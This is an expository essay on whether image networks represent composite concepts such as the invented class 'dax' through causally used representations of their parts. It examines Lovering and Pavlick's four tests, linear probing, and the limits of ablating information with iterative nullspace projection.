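# Whether neural networks build composite concepts from representations of their parts

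## What a causal link between part and whole would be

A neural network that sorts pictures can respond to simple properties, such as whether a shape is oval, and to categories that combine several properties. Cognitive scientists use "concept" to mean whatever represents a property or category in a mind, and researchers now use the word for networks too. For example, "dax" is an invented class of pictures whose shapes are oval, lie in a horizontal layout and have clean edges. "Dax" is a composite concept, and "oval", "horizontal" and "clean" are its constituent concepts. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) found that image networks represent such constituents in a form that researchers can read and remove separately, but found no evidence that these representations cause the network to recognise the composite.

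### Reading and editing a network

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum, called its activation. Fodor and Pylyshyn described networks in much these terms in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), and the description still holds. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference between those networks and today's mainly to scale. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does its task well.

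The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, and each later layer computes its activations from earlier ones. For a given picture, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The encoder is the part of the network that turns the picture into a vector. A final step, the prediction, turns that vector into a class name.

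A network's units aren't labeled in advance, so researchers usually test whether a vector carries the information "oval" by using a probe, a small classifier trained on the vectors without changing the network. They train the probe on vectors from pictures labeled as containing ovals or not, then check whether it sorts new vectors correctly. Lovering and Pavlick use linear probes, which multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information in a simple form, but not whether any other part of the network uses it.

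Ablating "oval" means changing the vector so that it no longer separates ovals from other shapes. Suppose pictures of ovals and pictures of rectangles form two clouds of points in the activation space. Flattening the space along the direction that separates the clouds mixes them. The researcher can then run the predictor on the flattened vector and see which class names it produces. In Lovering and Pavlick's system, the predictor is also a linear classifier on the encoder's output, so the probe for "oval" and the predictor of "dax" use the same vector.

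### From Fodor's conditions to four tests

To decide what counts as a concept at all, Lovering and Pavlick went to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1998 book *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* laid down five conditions. Fodor called them "non-negotiable", as Keil and Wilson (2000), in *The Concept Concept*, report in their review of the book. In plain words:

1. Concepts are particular things in a mind that act as causes and effects. The thought of rain can make someone pick up an umbrella, and she can have that thought on a dry day. Fodor's term for a concept becoming active on some occasion is "tokening".
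2. Concepts apply to things in the world, and things fall under them.
3. Concepts are parts of thoughts and of one another, and a whole gets its content from the contents of its parts.
4. People learn quite a lot of their concepts.
5. Concepts are public. Two people can have the very same concept, which is more than having two similar ones.

Fodor's theory does not quite fit the use of "dax" as an example. He was an atomist. As Stainton and Viger (2000) explain, he held that having one concept never requires having another, and he thought that most single words have no definition. On that view, someone who learned "dax" as a new word might acquire a concept with no parts that happens to pick out the same pictures as "clean horizontal oval". Lovering and Pavlick avoid the problem by defining each of their classes as a combination, in the way that "ice" combines "water" and "solid". This is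 reasonable for a test, though a network trained only on class names has no access to those definitions.

Lovering and Pavlick's pictures vary in shape (rectangle, oval or polygon), layout (horizontal, vertical or ring) and stroke (clean or fuzzy). These eight values are the simple concepts, and each class combines one value of each kind, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes. Lovering and Pavlick turn Fodor's five conditions into four tests by merging the second condition with the fifth, splitting the third in two, and leaving out the fourth because few people doubt that modern networks learn. They regard passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for meeting Fodor's conditions.

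The merged condition, `is_grounded`, requires the network to label every picture x correctly, so `predict(encode(x))` must equal the true label of x. If the ovals in a dax become rectangles and nothing else changes, the answer should change to "blick", the class of clean horizontal rectangles. If the ovals only move or grow, the answer should stay the same. This condition tests only the network's behaviour, so a network can meet it regardless of how it computes its answers internally.

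The third condition gives `is_token_of_type`, which requires `has_concept(encode(x), c)` to be true for every constituent c of the true label, where `has_concept` is the probe. This is demanding because the same probe must work wherever the concept occurs, so a detector for "vertical" that works among ovals must also work among polygons. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued for this kind of sameness with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "rabbits" is the same concept in both premises, not merely a similar one.

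The other half of the third condition, is_modular, requires that ablating one constituent makes its probe fail while the probes for all the others still succeed. Taking "John" out of "John loves Mary" should leave an empty slot followed by "loves Mary", and taking "horizontal" out of a dax should leave an oval with no particular layout.

Fodor's first condition, that concepts are causes, becomes the test `is_causal`. If c is a constituent of the true label, `predict(ablate(encode(x), c))` should fall to chance; if c is not a constituent, the prediction should not change. When layout is ablated from the encoding of a dax, shape and stroke still narrow the 18 classes to three, so a network that passes would name the right class one time in three, not one time in eighteen. Lovering and Pavlick therefore score layout, shape and stroke separately. Accuracy on layout should drop to 33%, while accuracy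 on shape and stroke should stay high.

Fodor's view depends mostly on this last test. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a machine is symbolic only if the structure of its symbols affects how it runs. In such a machine, they wrote, "change the symbols and the system behaves quite differently". The test also makes up for a weakness of is_grounded, since a network could answer correctly even if the representations a probe finds in it play no part in the answer.

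The results of all four tests depend on the probe and the ablation method as well as the network, so the same network can fail with one ablation method and pass with another.

### Two systems with the same answers

Russin and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans that shows why behaviour on familiar sentences cannot reveal whether a speaker builds their meanings from the words. A tiny language has ten names and ten predicates, which yield 100 sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both understand all 100 sentences. To tell the speakers apart, Evans proposed adding a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker then understood it in others. In principle, one could also examine the speaker's internal workings.

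The 18 picture classes allow the same contrast. A symbolic system for them needs one node each for shape, layout and stroke, all feeding a fourth node that outputs the class name. This system passes all four tests by construction. When the picture changes from ovals to rectangles, the shape node changes and the name changes with it. The same layout node serves all 18 classes, so "horizontal" has the same value in a dax as in a blick. Blanking the layout node leaves shape and stroke untouched. Once layout is blank, the class node can only narrow the name down to three.

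A template system stores each class as an unanalysed template. It has 18 nodes, one per class, and each node switches on when the picture matches its template. No node stands for "oval". With good templates, the system passes is_grounded as easily as the symbolic system does. A little arithmetic shows that it also passes at least one of the other tests.

For a dax, the 18 nodes give a vector with 1 in the dax place and 0 in the other seventeen. Six of the classes are oval, so a linear probe can detect ovals by adding up their six places, although the system has no concept "oval" of its own. Ablating shape means subtracting from each place the average of the six places for classes with that shape. The dax vector then has 5/6 in the dax place, −1/6 in the other five oval places and 0 in the remaining twelve. For any picture, the six places for each shape now add up to zero, so a linear probe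 can no longer detect shape. Probes for layout and stroke still work. The largest number is still in the dax place, and the system still answers "dax".

So on familiar classes the template system passes is_modular and fails is_causal. New combinations reveal that it uses templates, much as Evans proposed. A probe for "oval" trained without any daxes has learned nothing about the dax place, so it fails on daxes. This is why Lovering and Pavlick train their probes on some classes and test them on the others. The safeguard is weaker for a real network than for this toy system, because real matches come in degrees. A clean horizontal oval would partly match the template for a fuzzy one, and a probe could generalise because of that resemblance.

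### Three claims about parts and wholes

"The network represents daxes in terms of ovals" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest interpretation is covariation, which means that a researcher can read both the parts and the whole from the network and that they vary together. Accurate probes for "oval", "horizontal", "clean" and "dax" would show it if "dax" was detected when, and only when, the other three were. The claim would be false if no probe could find "oval" in a network that recognises daxes well, or if the network kept answering "dax" where a reliable probe found a rectangle. Covariation is easy to get and is very weak evidence of a causal link, because the picture determines both the parts and the label. Any two accurate readings of the same picture will agree however the network is wired, just as two thermometers in one room agree. The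 template system shows perfect covariation on the classes its probes have been exposed to.

A same-layer link is the stronger claim that the prediction of the composite depends on the representation of the constituent in the same activations. is_causal tests this link. To show it, a researcher keeps the picture fixed, removes "horizontal" from the vector, and finds that the network can no longer tell a dax from its vertical and ring-shaped counterparts but can still tell ovals from rectangles. Accurate predictions of layout after "horizontal" is completely gone would refute the claim. If a second trace of "horizontal" survives elsewhere in the vector, an unchanged prediction doesn't show whether the network uses that trace. An ablation that wrecks the whole vector isn't evidence for the link either, because accuracy then falls on everything.

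In a cross-layer link, the constituents' representations in an earlier layer cause the composite's representation in a later one. Lovering and Pavlick proposed, as a possible explanation of their result, that "oval" and "horizontal" become active early, the network combines them, and the last layer holds "dax" as a symbol in its own right. The direct test would be to change "horizontal" to "vertical" in the early layer, let the rest of the network run, and see whether the late representation becomes that of a vertical clean oval. The claim would be false if the late representation stayed the same after "horizontal" was thoroughly changed at every layer where it is present. Evidence that the composite forms before its constituents would also count against the claim. Finding that the constituents form first is only weak support, since simple properties might be readable early for reasons unrelated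 to the composite.

A network can have either of these links without the other. Suppose an early layer combines the parts into "dax", and copies of "oval" and "horizontal" also reach the last layer, where nothing uses them. Deleting the copies would change no answer, so the same-layer test would come out negative even though the network built the whole from its parts. Now suppose the last layer holds only the three constituents, and the prediction combines them directly, as the class node does in the symbolic system. The same-layer link is then present, but there is no composite representation for earlier layers to produce.

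Negative results of both kinds also depend on where the researcher looks, because a constituent may play a causal role in a network without having a unit to itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both mismatched. A search for sets of units that played the role of the intermediate steps found none. The researchers found the causal structure when they rotated the space spanned by the neurons of one hidden layer, which let them treat directions across many units as the variables.

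Fodor would have asked for more than either link. He and Pylyshyn point out that in a symbolic machine, the expression "A&B" literally contains the expression "A". In a network diagram with one node labelled "A&B" and another labelled "A", activity in one node may cause activity in the other, but neither node is part of the other. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) restates this contrast between causal connection and structural relations as the core of their case against networks. The three-node system's arrows run from parts to whole, and it passes every test, but its class node does not contain a shape node either. The four tests check for causes and separable parts, and a system can have both without the whole literally containing its parts.

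### Only conjunctions

The pictures also test only conjunction, the simplest kind of combination. A dax is anything oval, horizontal and clean, and the order of the three doesn't matter. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that this leaves out every case in which the order of the parts matters. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts but differ in who has which role. A system that kept an unordered set of active concepts could handle all 18 classes but would confuse those two sentences.

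Even two-word phrases often work differently. Keil and Wilson point out that a thing made only of plastic parts must be plastic, but a thing made only of small parts need not be small. They also note that people expect an arctic bicycle to have studded tyres, although such tyres are typical of neither the Arctic nor bicycles. Even if a network passed all four tests on daxes and blicks, that would not show how it handles combinations like these.

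A failure is also hard to generalize, because this setting requires few templates. Eighteen templates can replace the eight simple concepts, a small addition for a network with thousands of units. With ten respects of three values each, a network would need either 59,049 templates or 30 simple concepts, so one that did without the parts in the small case might need them in the large one.

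## Testing whether the parts are represented and reusable

A part can't cause a network to recognize a whole unless the network represents the part. Lovering and Pavlick therefore tested for grounding (`is_grounded`), reuse (`is_token_of_type`) and modularity (`is_modular`) before testing for causality.

### Pictures, encoders and classifiers

Each synthetic picture shows several shapes of one kind, and the training set has 1,000 pictures for each of the 18 classes.

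Lovering and Pavlick compared five encoders. The first is a residual network, a deep image network whose blocks add their output to their input. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two more come from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One is also a residual network, and the other is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Lovering and Pavlick trained the last two, a residual network and a small four-layer network, from random weights on the 18 classes.

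The three pretrained encoders stayed frozen, so only the added linear classifier learned what a dax is. A test on "dax" can therefore show which parts of an encoder's vector the classifier uses, but not that the encoder itself built a representation of a dax from its parts. The two networks trained on the classes are a fairer test of that, because their training could shape the encoder around the composites.

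People find some of the classes hard to tell apart. Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 online workers three examples of each class and asked them to sort new pictures into the 18 classes. Across 1,500 answers, the majority label matched the intended one 63% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Many mistakes involved clean and fuzzy edges, which are hard to distinguish in small pictures. Lovering and Pavlick reasonably argue that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk can still have the concept of a cat. Still, a "correct" answer in these tests matches how the picture was generated, and not necessarily what people see.

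### Grounding: pictures that differ in one attribute

For the grounding test, Lovering and Pavlick generated 1,000 sets of background details, such as the positions and sizes of the shapes, and rendered each set in all 18 versions. Two versions of the same set can therefore differ only in shape and whatever else a change of shape alters. If the system answers "dax" for one and "blick" for the other, the change of shape caused the change in answer. The systems named about 98% of these pictures correctly.

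Because the scores were so high, Lovering and Pavlick made a coloured version of the training set to test when grounding would break down. Each class had its own colour, which appeared in 90%, 99% or 100% of its pictures. In the test pictures, colour was just another background detail. When colour had matched the class 99% of the time in training, the pretrained models got 75% right. Even when it had matched every time, the pretrained models followed shape rather than colour about half the time. The networks without pretraining did worse, and Lovering and Pavlick conclude that pretraining gives a network a preference for shape over colour.

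The drop from 98% to 75% is weak evidence about whether the systems use concepts. In the 99% condition, only about ten of the 1,000 daxes are not red, and in the 100% condition "red" would fit the training data as well as "clean horizontal oval" does. As Lovering and Pavlick point out, a Naive Bayes classifier, which represents each attribute explicitly and combines their probabilities, could make the same mistakes. The good score on ordinary pictures doesn't settle the question either, since a system of 18 templates could match it.

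### Reuse: one detector across classes

For the reuse test, Lovering and Pavlick varied how many classes they trained each probe on. They call a set of classes a "slice" if the classes differ in only one attribute. The clean ovals, for example, form a slice of three classes that differ only in layout. Three shapes and two strokes give six such layout slices. In the harder condition, they trained the layout probe on one slice and tested it on classes outside that slice. In the easier condition, they trained it on five slices, or 15 classes, and tested it on the remaining three classes.

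All the probes scored above 99% on the classes they were trained on. On unseen classes, probes trained on a single slice scored around 75%, compared with 33% by chance for layout and shape and 50% for stroke. Probes trained on all slices but one did better.

These classes were unseen only by the probe, so the test shows whether an encoder represents "vertical" in the same way among ovals and among rectangles, not whether a network trained without vertical rectangles can handle them. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained residual networks from scratch on pictures with two labelled attributes, such as a digit and its colour. With three values per attribute and two training combinations per value, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy at recognising digits fell by around 78% on new ones.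 Training on up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations still left a large gap, while training on a greater variety of combinations narrowed it.

### What a transferring probe shows

A probe that transfers to new classes is evidence of a reusable part because its weights stay fixed when it is tested on them. During training on clean ovals, the probe can use any feature that separates the three layouts, even one that exists only for clean ovals. Such a feature would not help with fuzzy rectangles. If the probe still works on those, something in the vector must respond to layout in much the same way regardless of shape and stroke.

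This evidence is stronger when the new classes differ more from the training classes. If the researcher leaves out the fuzzy polygons, the probe still learns from clean polygons and fuzzy ovals, so a template system with graded matches might pass just because the new class resembles those. The harder condition includes classes that share neither shape nor stroke with the training examples, such as fuzzy rectangles and fuzzy polygons after training on clean ovals. Accuracy on these classes is more informative than the average.

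Running the same probes on an encoder with random, untrained weights also helps, because some attributes are easy to read from almost any transformation of the pixels. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes this comparison on synthetic drawings of faces. Linear probes recovered the attributes with an overall R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.92 from a pretrained encoder and 0.39 from a random one. The pretrained encoder's probes extrapolated better on geometric attributes, but the random encoder's did better throughout on the saturation of the skin colour. Lovering and Pavlick's two networks without pretraining don't provide this baseline, because both had been trained on the classes.

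Too few combinations in training can make a reusable part look as if it were not reusable. Suppose that each vector has only two numbers, that going from horizontal to vertical adds (1, 1), and that going from oval to rectangle adds (2, 0):

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Oval | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Rectangle | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |

Layout has the same effect on both shapes. But a probe trained only on ovals will tend to put its boundary halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and to classify a shape as vertical whenever its two numbers add up to more than 1. Both rectangles meet this condition, so the probe classifies both as vertical. A probe trained on ovals and rectangles can learn to use only the second number, which always identifies the layout correctly.

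A score of 75% after training on one slice is therefore not good evidence against reuse. Uselis and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for two attributes. If every vector is the sum of one piece for each attribute's value, and the pieces are independent enough, a linear classifier trained on two combinations per value can get every other combination right, but a single slice provides only one combination per value.

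Correlated attributes cause the opposite error, in which a probe scores well without detecting the part. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), probes were trained to identify digits from pictures in which each digit had its own texture. They scored an average of 98.7% across ten frozen representations when texture and digit matched, and 0.5% when the two conflicted. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a probe was trained to output the colour of node A in a diagram. On some image patches it reached 100% by outputting the patch's own colour, without identifying node A. The remedy was to add diagrams with no node A, for which the right answer was "not applicable".

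Lovering and Pavlick's design avoids this problem for the attributes they defined, because each layout occurs equally often with each shape and stroke. Each of their pictures also contains only one kind of shape, so a probe does not need to match attributes to shapes. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* reports that when a drawing contained two faces, a single linear readout did not reliably match each face with its attributes.

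### Modularity: removing one part and checking the others

Even if one detector finds "vertical" everywhere, the encoder may represent it in a way that overlaps with "oval". To test for this overlap, Lovering and Pavlick removed all three layout values from the vectors using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method removes the directions that a linear classifier relies on. The layout probe should then do no better than chance, while the probes for shape and stroke should still score high if there is no overlap. They repeated this for shape and for stroke.

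"High" meant above 75%, a mark that Lovering and Pavlick call arbitrary. It is less demanding for stroke, where it lies halfway between guessing and a perfect score, than for layout and shape, where it lies nearly two-thirds of the way up. A bigger problem is that the one-slice probes scored only around 75% on unseen classes before any removal, so a probe that falls slightly below the mark afterward may not have been harmed by the removal. Comparing each probe's scores before and after removal would be a better test than a fixed mark.

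All five encoders largely passed, with low scores for the removed attribute and mostly high scores for the others. Results varied more when the probes and the removal were trained on one slice of the data. In that case, removing one attribute sometimes made another harder to detect. Lovering and Pavlick take this as a sign that the networks may not fully meet Fodor's criteria, since an "oval" that can't be fully separated from "vertical" can't easily be the same "oval" in every combination. They still call the evidence "hardly damning" and suggest that more varied training might be enough to fix the problem.

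The two-number example shows how such damage can occur. Flattening the space along (1, 1) makes horizontal and vertical coincide for both shapes, as intended, but it also reduces the distance between ovals and rectangles from 2 to about 1.4, because the shape direction is not perpendicular to the layout direction. Shape is still readable here, but in a real network the pictures of each class are spread out, so a shorter distance means more errors.

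When Lovering and Pavlick removed layout from the CLIP vision transformer's vectors in the easier condition, the layout probe scored far below chance. They count this as a pass because the probe no longer identifies layout correctly. But a probe that is wrong much more often than a guesser must still be responding to layout in some way, so some information about layout remains in the vectors.

### What full generalisation would require

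The reuse and modularity tests would both be easy to pass if each part added a fixed step to the vector and the steps for different attributes were perpendicular. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that this arrangement is necessary for a strict kind of generalisation to unseen combinations. ("Orthogonal" means perpendicular.)

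Their proof covers attributes with two values each. Lovering and Pavlick's pictures can illustrate it if we keep only ovals and rectangles, horizontal and vertical layouts, and clean and fuzzy strokes, which leaves eight classes. The encoder is fixed and gives each class one vector. A linear classifier for each attribute learns from some of the classes by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step. The classifiers must meet three requirements:

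- **Divisibility:** for each of the eight combinations, there is a region of the space where the classifiers together give that answer.
- **Transferability:** after learning from any permitted training set, the classifiers are right about all eight classes.
- **Stability:** classifiers that learned from different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every picture.

The theorem holds under either of two rules about which sets are permitted. One allows any five of the eight classes. The other allows any class together with the three neighbours that differ from it in one attribute, and it makes the argument easier to follow:

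1. If a linear classifier can separate its training points, gradient descent brings it towards the boundary with the widest margin, which stays as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides.
2. Train the shape classifier on the dax and its three neighbours. The only rectangle among them is the blick, so the blick must lie exactly on the edge of the margin. Every class is the odd one out in some permitted set, and stability keeps the boundary the same in all of them. All eight classes therefore lie on the edge of the margin, which means that every oval gets one shape score and every rectangle gets another, whatever their layout and stroke.
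3. The widest margin follows the shortest line from the blick to the oval side. That line might end at a mixture of the three oval classes. In the set centred on the blick, the shortest line likewise joins the dax to some mixture of rectangles, and stability makes the step from rectangle to oval the same in both cases. If the mixture of ovals included the vertical one, the step would lower the score for "horizontal". But the same step, taken from the mixture of rectangles to the dax, can only raise that score or leave it unchanged. So neither mixture includes a vertical class, and by the same reasoning neither includes a fuzzy one. The line runs straight from the blick to the dax.
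4. The step from rectangle to oval is therefore the same for every pair of classes that differ only in shape. This also holds for layout and stroke, so each vector is a sum of one piece per attribute.
5. Changing the layout never changes the shape score, by step 2. The layout step must then be perpendicular to the direction that the shape classifier uses, which is the direction of the shape step.

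The converse is true as well: in this two-valued setting, vectors with this structure guarantee that the classifiers generalise.

Most of the argument depends on stability. When stability is not required, Uselis and colleagues can construct sets of vectors that linear classifiers sort perfectly but that are far from being sums of parts, with an R² as low as 0.32, so perfect probes alone do not establish an additive code. Stability is also a demanding condition, and the 2026 paper treats it as an idealisation. Probes trained on different pictures rarely agree on exact probabilities, and Lovering and Pavlick's one-slice probes got some classes wrong. A network could generalise well enough for most purposes without meeting the theorem's conditions, so "requires" in the title applies to the ideal case. The theorem also takes the encoder as given and varies only the classifiers' training, but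 in practice the encoder learns from one particular dataset.

### How closely current vision models fit

Uselis and colleagues measured to what extent pretrained models have this structure. They used three sets of pictures with known attributes to test CLIP and its successors, the similar SigLIP models, and the DINO family, which learns from images without captions. They estimated the piece for a value such as "red" by averaging the vectors of all pictures with that value. They then added up the pieces for each picture and compared the sum with the picture's actual vector.

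The sums explained a moderate share of the variation, with R² between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Every model beat the baseline on every dataset. Uselis and colleagues first rescaled the vectors so that no single direction dominated. This step matters when comparing R² scores because, in one of their constructed examples, vectors with no information about one of the two attributes scored 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after it.

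In the pretrained models, the directions for different attributes were close to perpendicular. Their average absolute cosine similarity (0 for perpendicular directions) was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialised model. Linear probes trained on 10% of the combinations also tended to be more accurate on unseen combinations in models with a higher R². This is a correlation across models, and a better encoder might improve both measures without one causing the other.

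About half of the rescaled variation is not a sum of parts, which matters for the causal question. If a dax's vector were only the sum of "oval", "horizontal" and "clean", completely removing layout would leave a linear classifier unable to tell a dax from a vertical clean oval. Lovering and Pavlick's classifiers could still tell such classes apart after the removal, so either the removal was incomplete or the vectors also contained information specific to combinations.

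## Removing a part and watching the prediction of the whole

A probe can recover layout, shape and stroke from the encoders' vectors, but the classifier that names a dax may not use that information. Lovering and Pavlick's fourth test, `is_causal`, removes one attribute from the vector and checks which class names the classifier then produces.

### The test and its result

To test layout, the researcher encodes a picture of a dax, removes the components of the vector that separate the three layouts, and gives the result to the linear classifier that names the classes. If the classifier depends on the layout representation, it should now guess between "dax", "slup" and "surp", the three classes of clean ovals, but still tell a dax from a blick. Pavlick illustrated this with four classes in a talk the same year, *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks* (2022). After the removal,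 two of them should get half the probability each and the other two should get none. Requiring an even split is slightly stricter than requiring accuracy at chance, since a classifier that always named a horizontal class would also get the layout right a third of the time.

All five encoders failed. When Lovering and Pavlick removed an attribute, the classifier's accuracy on that attribute stayed far above chance, whether they fitted the removal to one slice of the data or to all slices but one, and on both seen and unseen classes. Further rounds of removal lowered accuracy on every attribute, including those they were not trying to remove, which they also count as a failure.

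Lovering and Pavlick titled this part of their paper "Representations are *Not* Causal", but their abstract says only that questions about causality remain open. In the talk, Pavlick said that the parts "might be causally implicated" in the whole and that a pretrained transformer might do better on such tests. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better because the result depends heavily on how well the part was removed.

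### Iterative nullspace projection

Lovering and Pavlick removed attributes with INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* as a way to remove information such as gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Take the classifier's weights, w, and compute the projection P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.
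3. Replace every vector x with Px. This subtracts the part of x that lies along w, so the classifier now gives every vector the same score.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

The "nullspace" in the name is the set of vectors that the classifier scores as zero. For an attribute with two values, each round removes one more dimension, because each new classifier's direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A classifier for the three layouts has three sets of weights, so one round can remove up to three dimensions.

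Ravfogel and colleagues explain that one round of INLP usually doesn't remove all the information, because several directions can each carry part of it. In one experiment, they took the words furthest towards "he" or "she" along the line between those two words. A linear classifier trained to tell the two groups apart was 100% accurate before INLP and 49.3% accurate after 35 rounds. A small neural network could still tell them apart 85.0% of the time, because INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can use.

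Lovering and Pavlick report their main results after the first round only, on the grounds that it removes the most salient direction.

### What one round can leave behind

A made-up example shows how much information a single round can miss. Suppose each vector has two features, and the averages for horizontal and vertical pictures differ by 2 on both. Within each layout, the features are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

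The best linear classifier weights each feature by its difference divided by its variance, so the weights are 2/1 and 2/4, a ratio of 4 to 1. Along this direction, the two averages are √(2²/1 + 2²/4) ≈ 2.24 standard deviations apart. The best boundary is halfway between them, 1.12 standard deviations from each, which gives an accuracy of about 87%.

One round of INLP removes the direction (4, 1) and leaves only the perpendicular direction, (−1, 4). The averages still differ along this direction by −2 + 8 = 6, and the standard deviation is √(1 + 64) ≈ 8.06, so a new classifier can reach about 64.5% accuracy. Much of the noisy second feature remains because the first classifier gave it little weight.

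Removing the direction in which the averages differ works better. That direction is (1, 1), which leaves only (1, −1), where the averages differ by 2 − 2 = 0. The two layouts now have identical distributions, so no classifier can tell them apart.

The problem gets worse when more features carry the attribute. If there are ten such pairs of features instead of one, a single round of INLP leaves enough information for 88% accuracy:

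| Direction removed | Best linear accuracy with 2 features | With 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | over 99.9% |
| The best classifier's weights (one round of INLP) | 64.5% | 88% |
| The difference between the averages | 50% | 50% |

A system like this can pass the modularity test and fail the causal test. This example assumes the features are centred on zero. A layout probe with weights of 4 and 1, trained before the removal, gives every projected vector the same score, so its accuracy drops to chance. That drop can be mistaken for proof that layout is gone. The classifier that names the classes will probably have somewhat different weights, since it has to separate 18 classes and not only three layouts. If it weights all 20 features equally, it still gets the layout right 88% of the time without retraining.

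Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the class-naming classifier relies on a different part of the representation than the probe does. In the example, though, the classifier and the probe use the same 20 features and differ only in their weights. Vertical also differs from horizontal in the same way in every class.

Whether this explains the real result depends partly on whether Lovering and Pavlick retrained the layout probe after the removal. They do not say whether they did, either in the paper or in the slides of Pavlick's talk. Their specification applies the same `has_concept` function before and after the removal, which suggests that the probe stayed fixed. One layout probe scored far below chance in the modularity test, which also fits a fixed probe. In the 20-feature example, a probe with weights in the ratio 5 to 1 would be nearly perfect before the removal but only 12% accurate afterwards,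 because the small part of its weights that survives points the wrong way. A probe retrained on the projected vectors would more likely score near chance, although a low score on unseen classes can have other causes.

The modularity test should use a new probe trained on the vectors after the removal, because a probe trained before the removal shows only that the removal disabled that probe.

### Why the classifiers may have failed

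Incomplete removal probably explains at least part of the failure. In the one-slice condition, Lovering and Pavlick could fit the layout removal to daxes, slups and surps alone. These three classes differ only in layout, so everything that linearly separates them counts as layout information, even if the network stores "dax" as a symbol of its own. Removing all of it would leave a linear classifier with almost nothing to tell the three apart, so even a system of 18 templates would pass the causal test on these classes. But Lovering and Pavlick report that the encoders failed the test on both seen and unseen classes, with one slice and with more. If the failure on seen classes was as large as they indicate (they don't show the figures), some linear information about layout must have survived the removal, which makes the result weak evidence against a causal link.

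If the classifier uses only a separate symbol for "dax", as Lovering and Pavlick suggest it may, the same pattern could appear even after a complete removal. Consider four classes with three features. The first feature is 1 for ovals and −1 for rectangles, the second is 1 for horizontal and −1 for vertical, and the third is the product of the first two:

| Class | Before removal | After removing layout |
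|---|---|---|
| Horizontal oval | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Vertical oval | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Horizontal rectangle | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) |
| Vertical rectangle | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |

After the removal, the four classes are at the corners of a square, so a linear classifier with one score per class can still tell them apart. But the horizontal classes now have the same average as the vertical ones, so a linear layout probe trained on all four learns nothing. Even a freshly trained probe would pass the modularity test, while the classifier would fail the causal test.

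Ravfogel and colleagues point out a similar effect in their setting, where gender might be undetectable across a whole dataset after removal but still detectable among nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise distinguishes between removing a concept from a whole dataset and removing it within each group that the main task defines.

The square also shows a limit of the test. Both the second and third features might have contributed to the classifier's scores before the removal, and its accuracy would still be perfect without the second. High accuracy after a complete removal therefore shows that the classifier can do without the shared representation of layout, but not that it ignored this representation in the intact vector.

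Non-linear coding is a less likely explanation because the class-naming classifier is linear. A neural network may well hold layout in forms that INLP can't remove, but a linear classifier could use only a few of them, such as the product in the table. In a deep network, later layers may restore what an edit removed, but that can't explain this result because the edited vector went straight to a linear classifier.

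Two more probes would help distinguish the remaining explanations. The researcher first trains a new linear layout probe on the edited vectors from all the classes. If it succeeds, the removal was incomplete. If it fails, the researcher trains another probe on the clean ovals alone and tests it on other classes, such as fuzzy rectangles. If that probe works only among the clean ovals, it relies on information specific to that combination. In the four-class example, a probe trained on the two ovals would use the third feature and get both rectangles wrong.

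### Damage from repeated removal

The decline in accuracy over later rounds is hard to interpret because INLP can cause it by itself. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) tested INLP on classifiers trained not to use the concept being removed, so removing it should make no difference to them.

In one of their tests, the classifier judged whether a sentence contained a number word, and the concept to remove was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance, at every degree of correlation between length and number words that they tried, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. They found a similar pattern with real sentences when they removed the presence of negation words from a classifier that detects contradictions, where accuracy fell to chance in every condition except the one with no correlation.

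Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even in favourable conditions. Suppose one set of features carries the concept, another carries the main task, and the first set is enough to identify the concept perfectly. A probe trained to maximise its margin can still give some weight to the task's features if they help separate the examples nearest the boundary. Projecting along the probe's direction then mixes the concept's features with the task's, and later rounds can't undo the mixing. Each round also tends to shorten the vectors, and after enough rounds nothing may be left.

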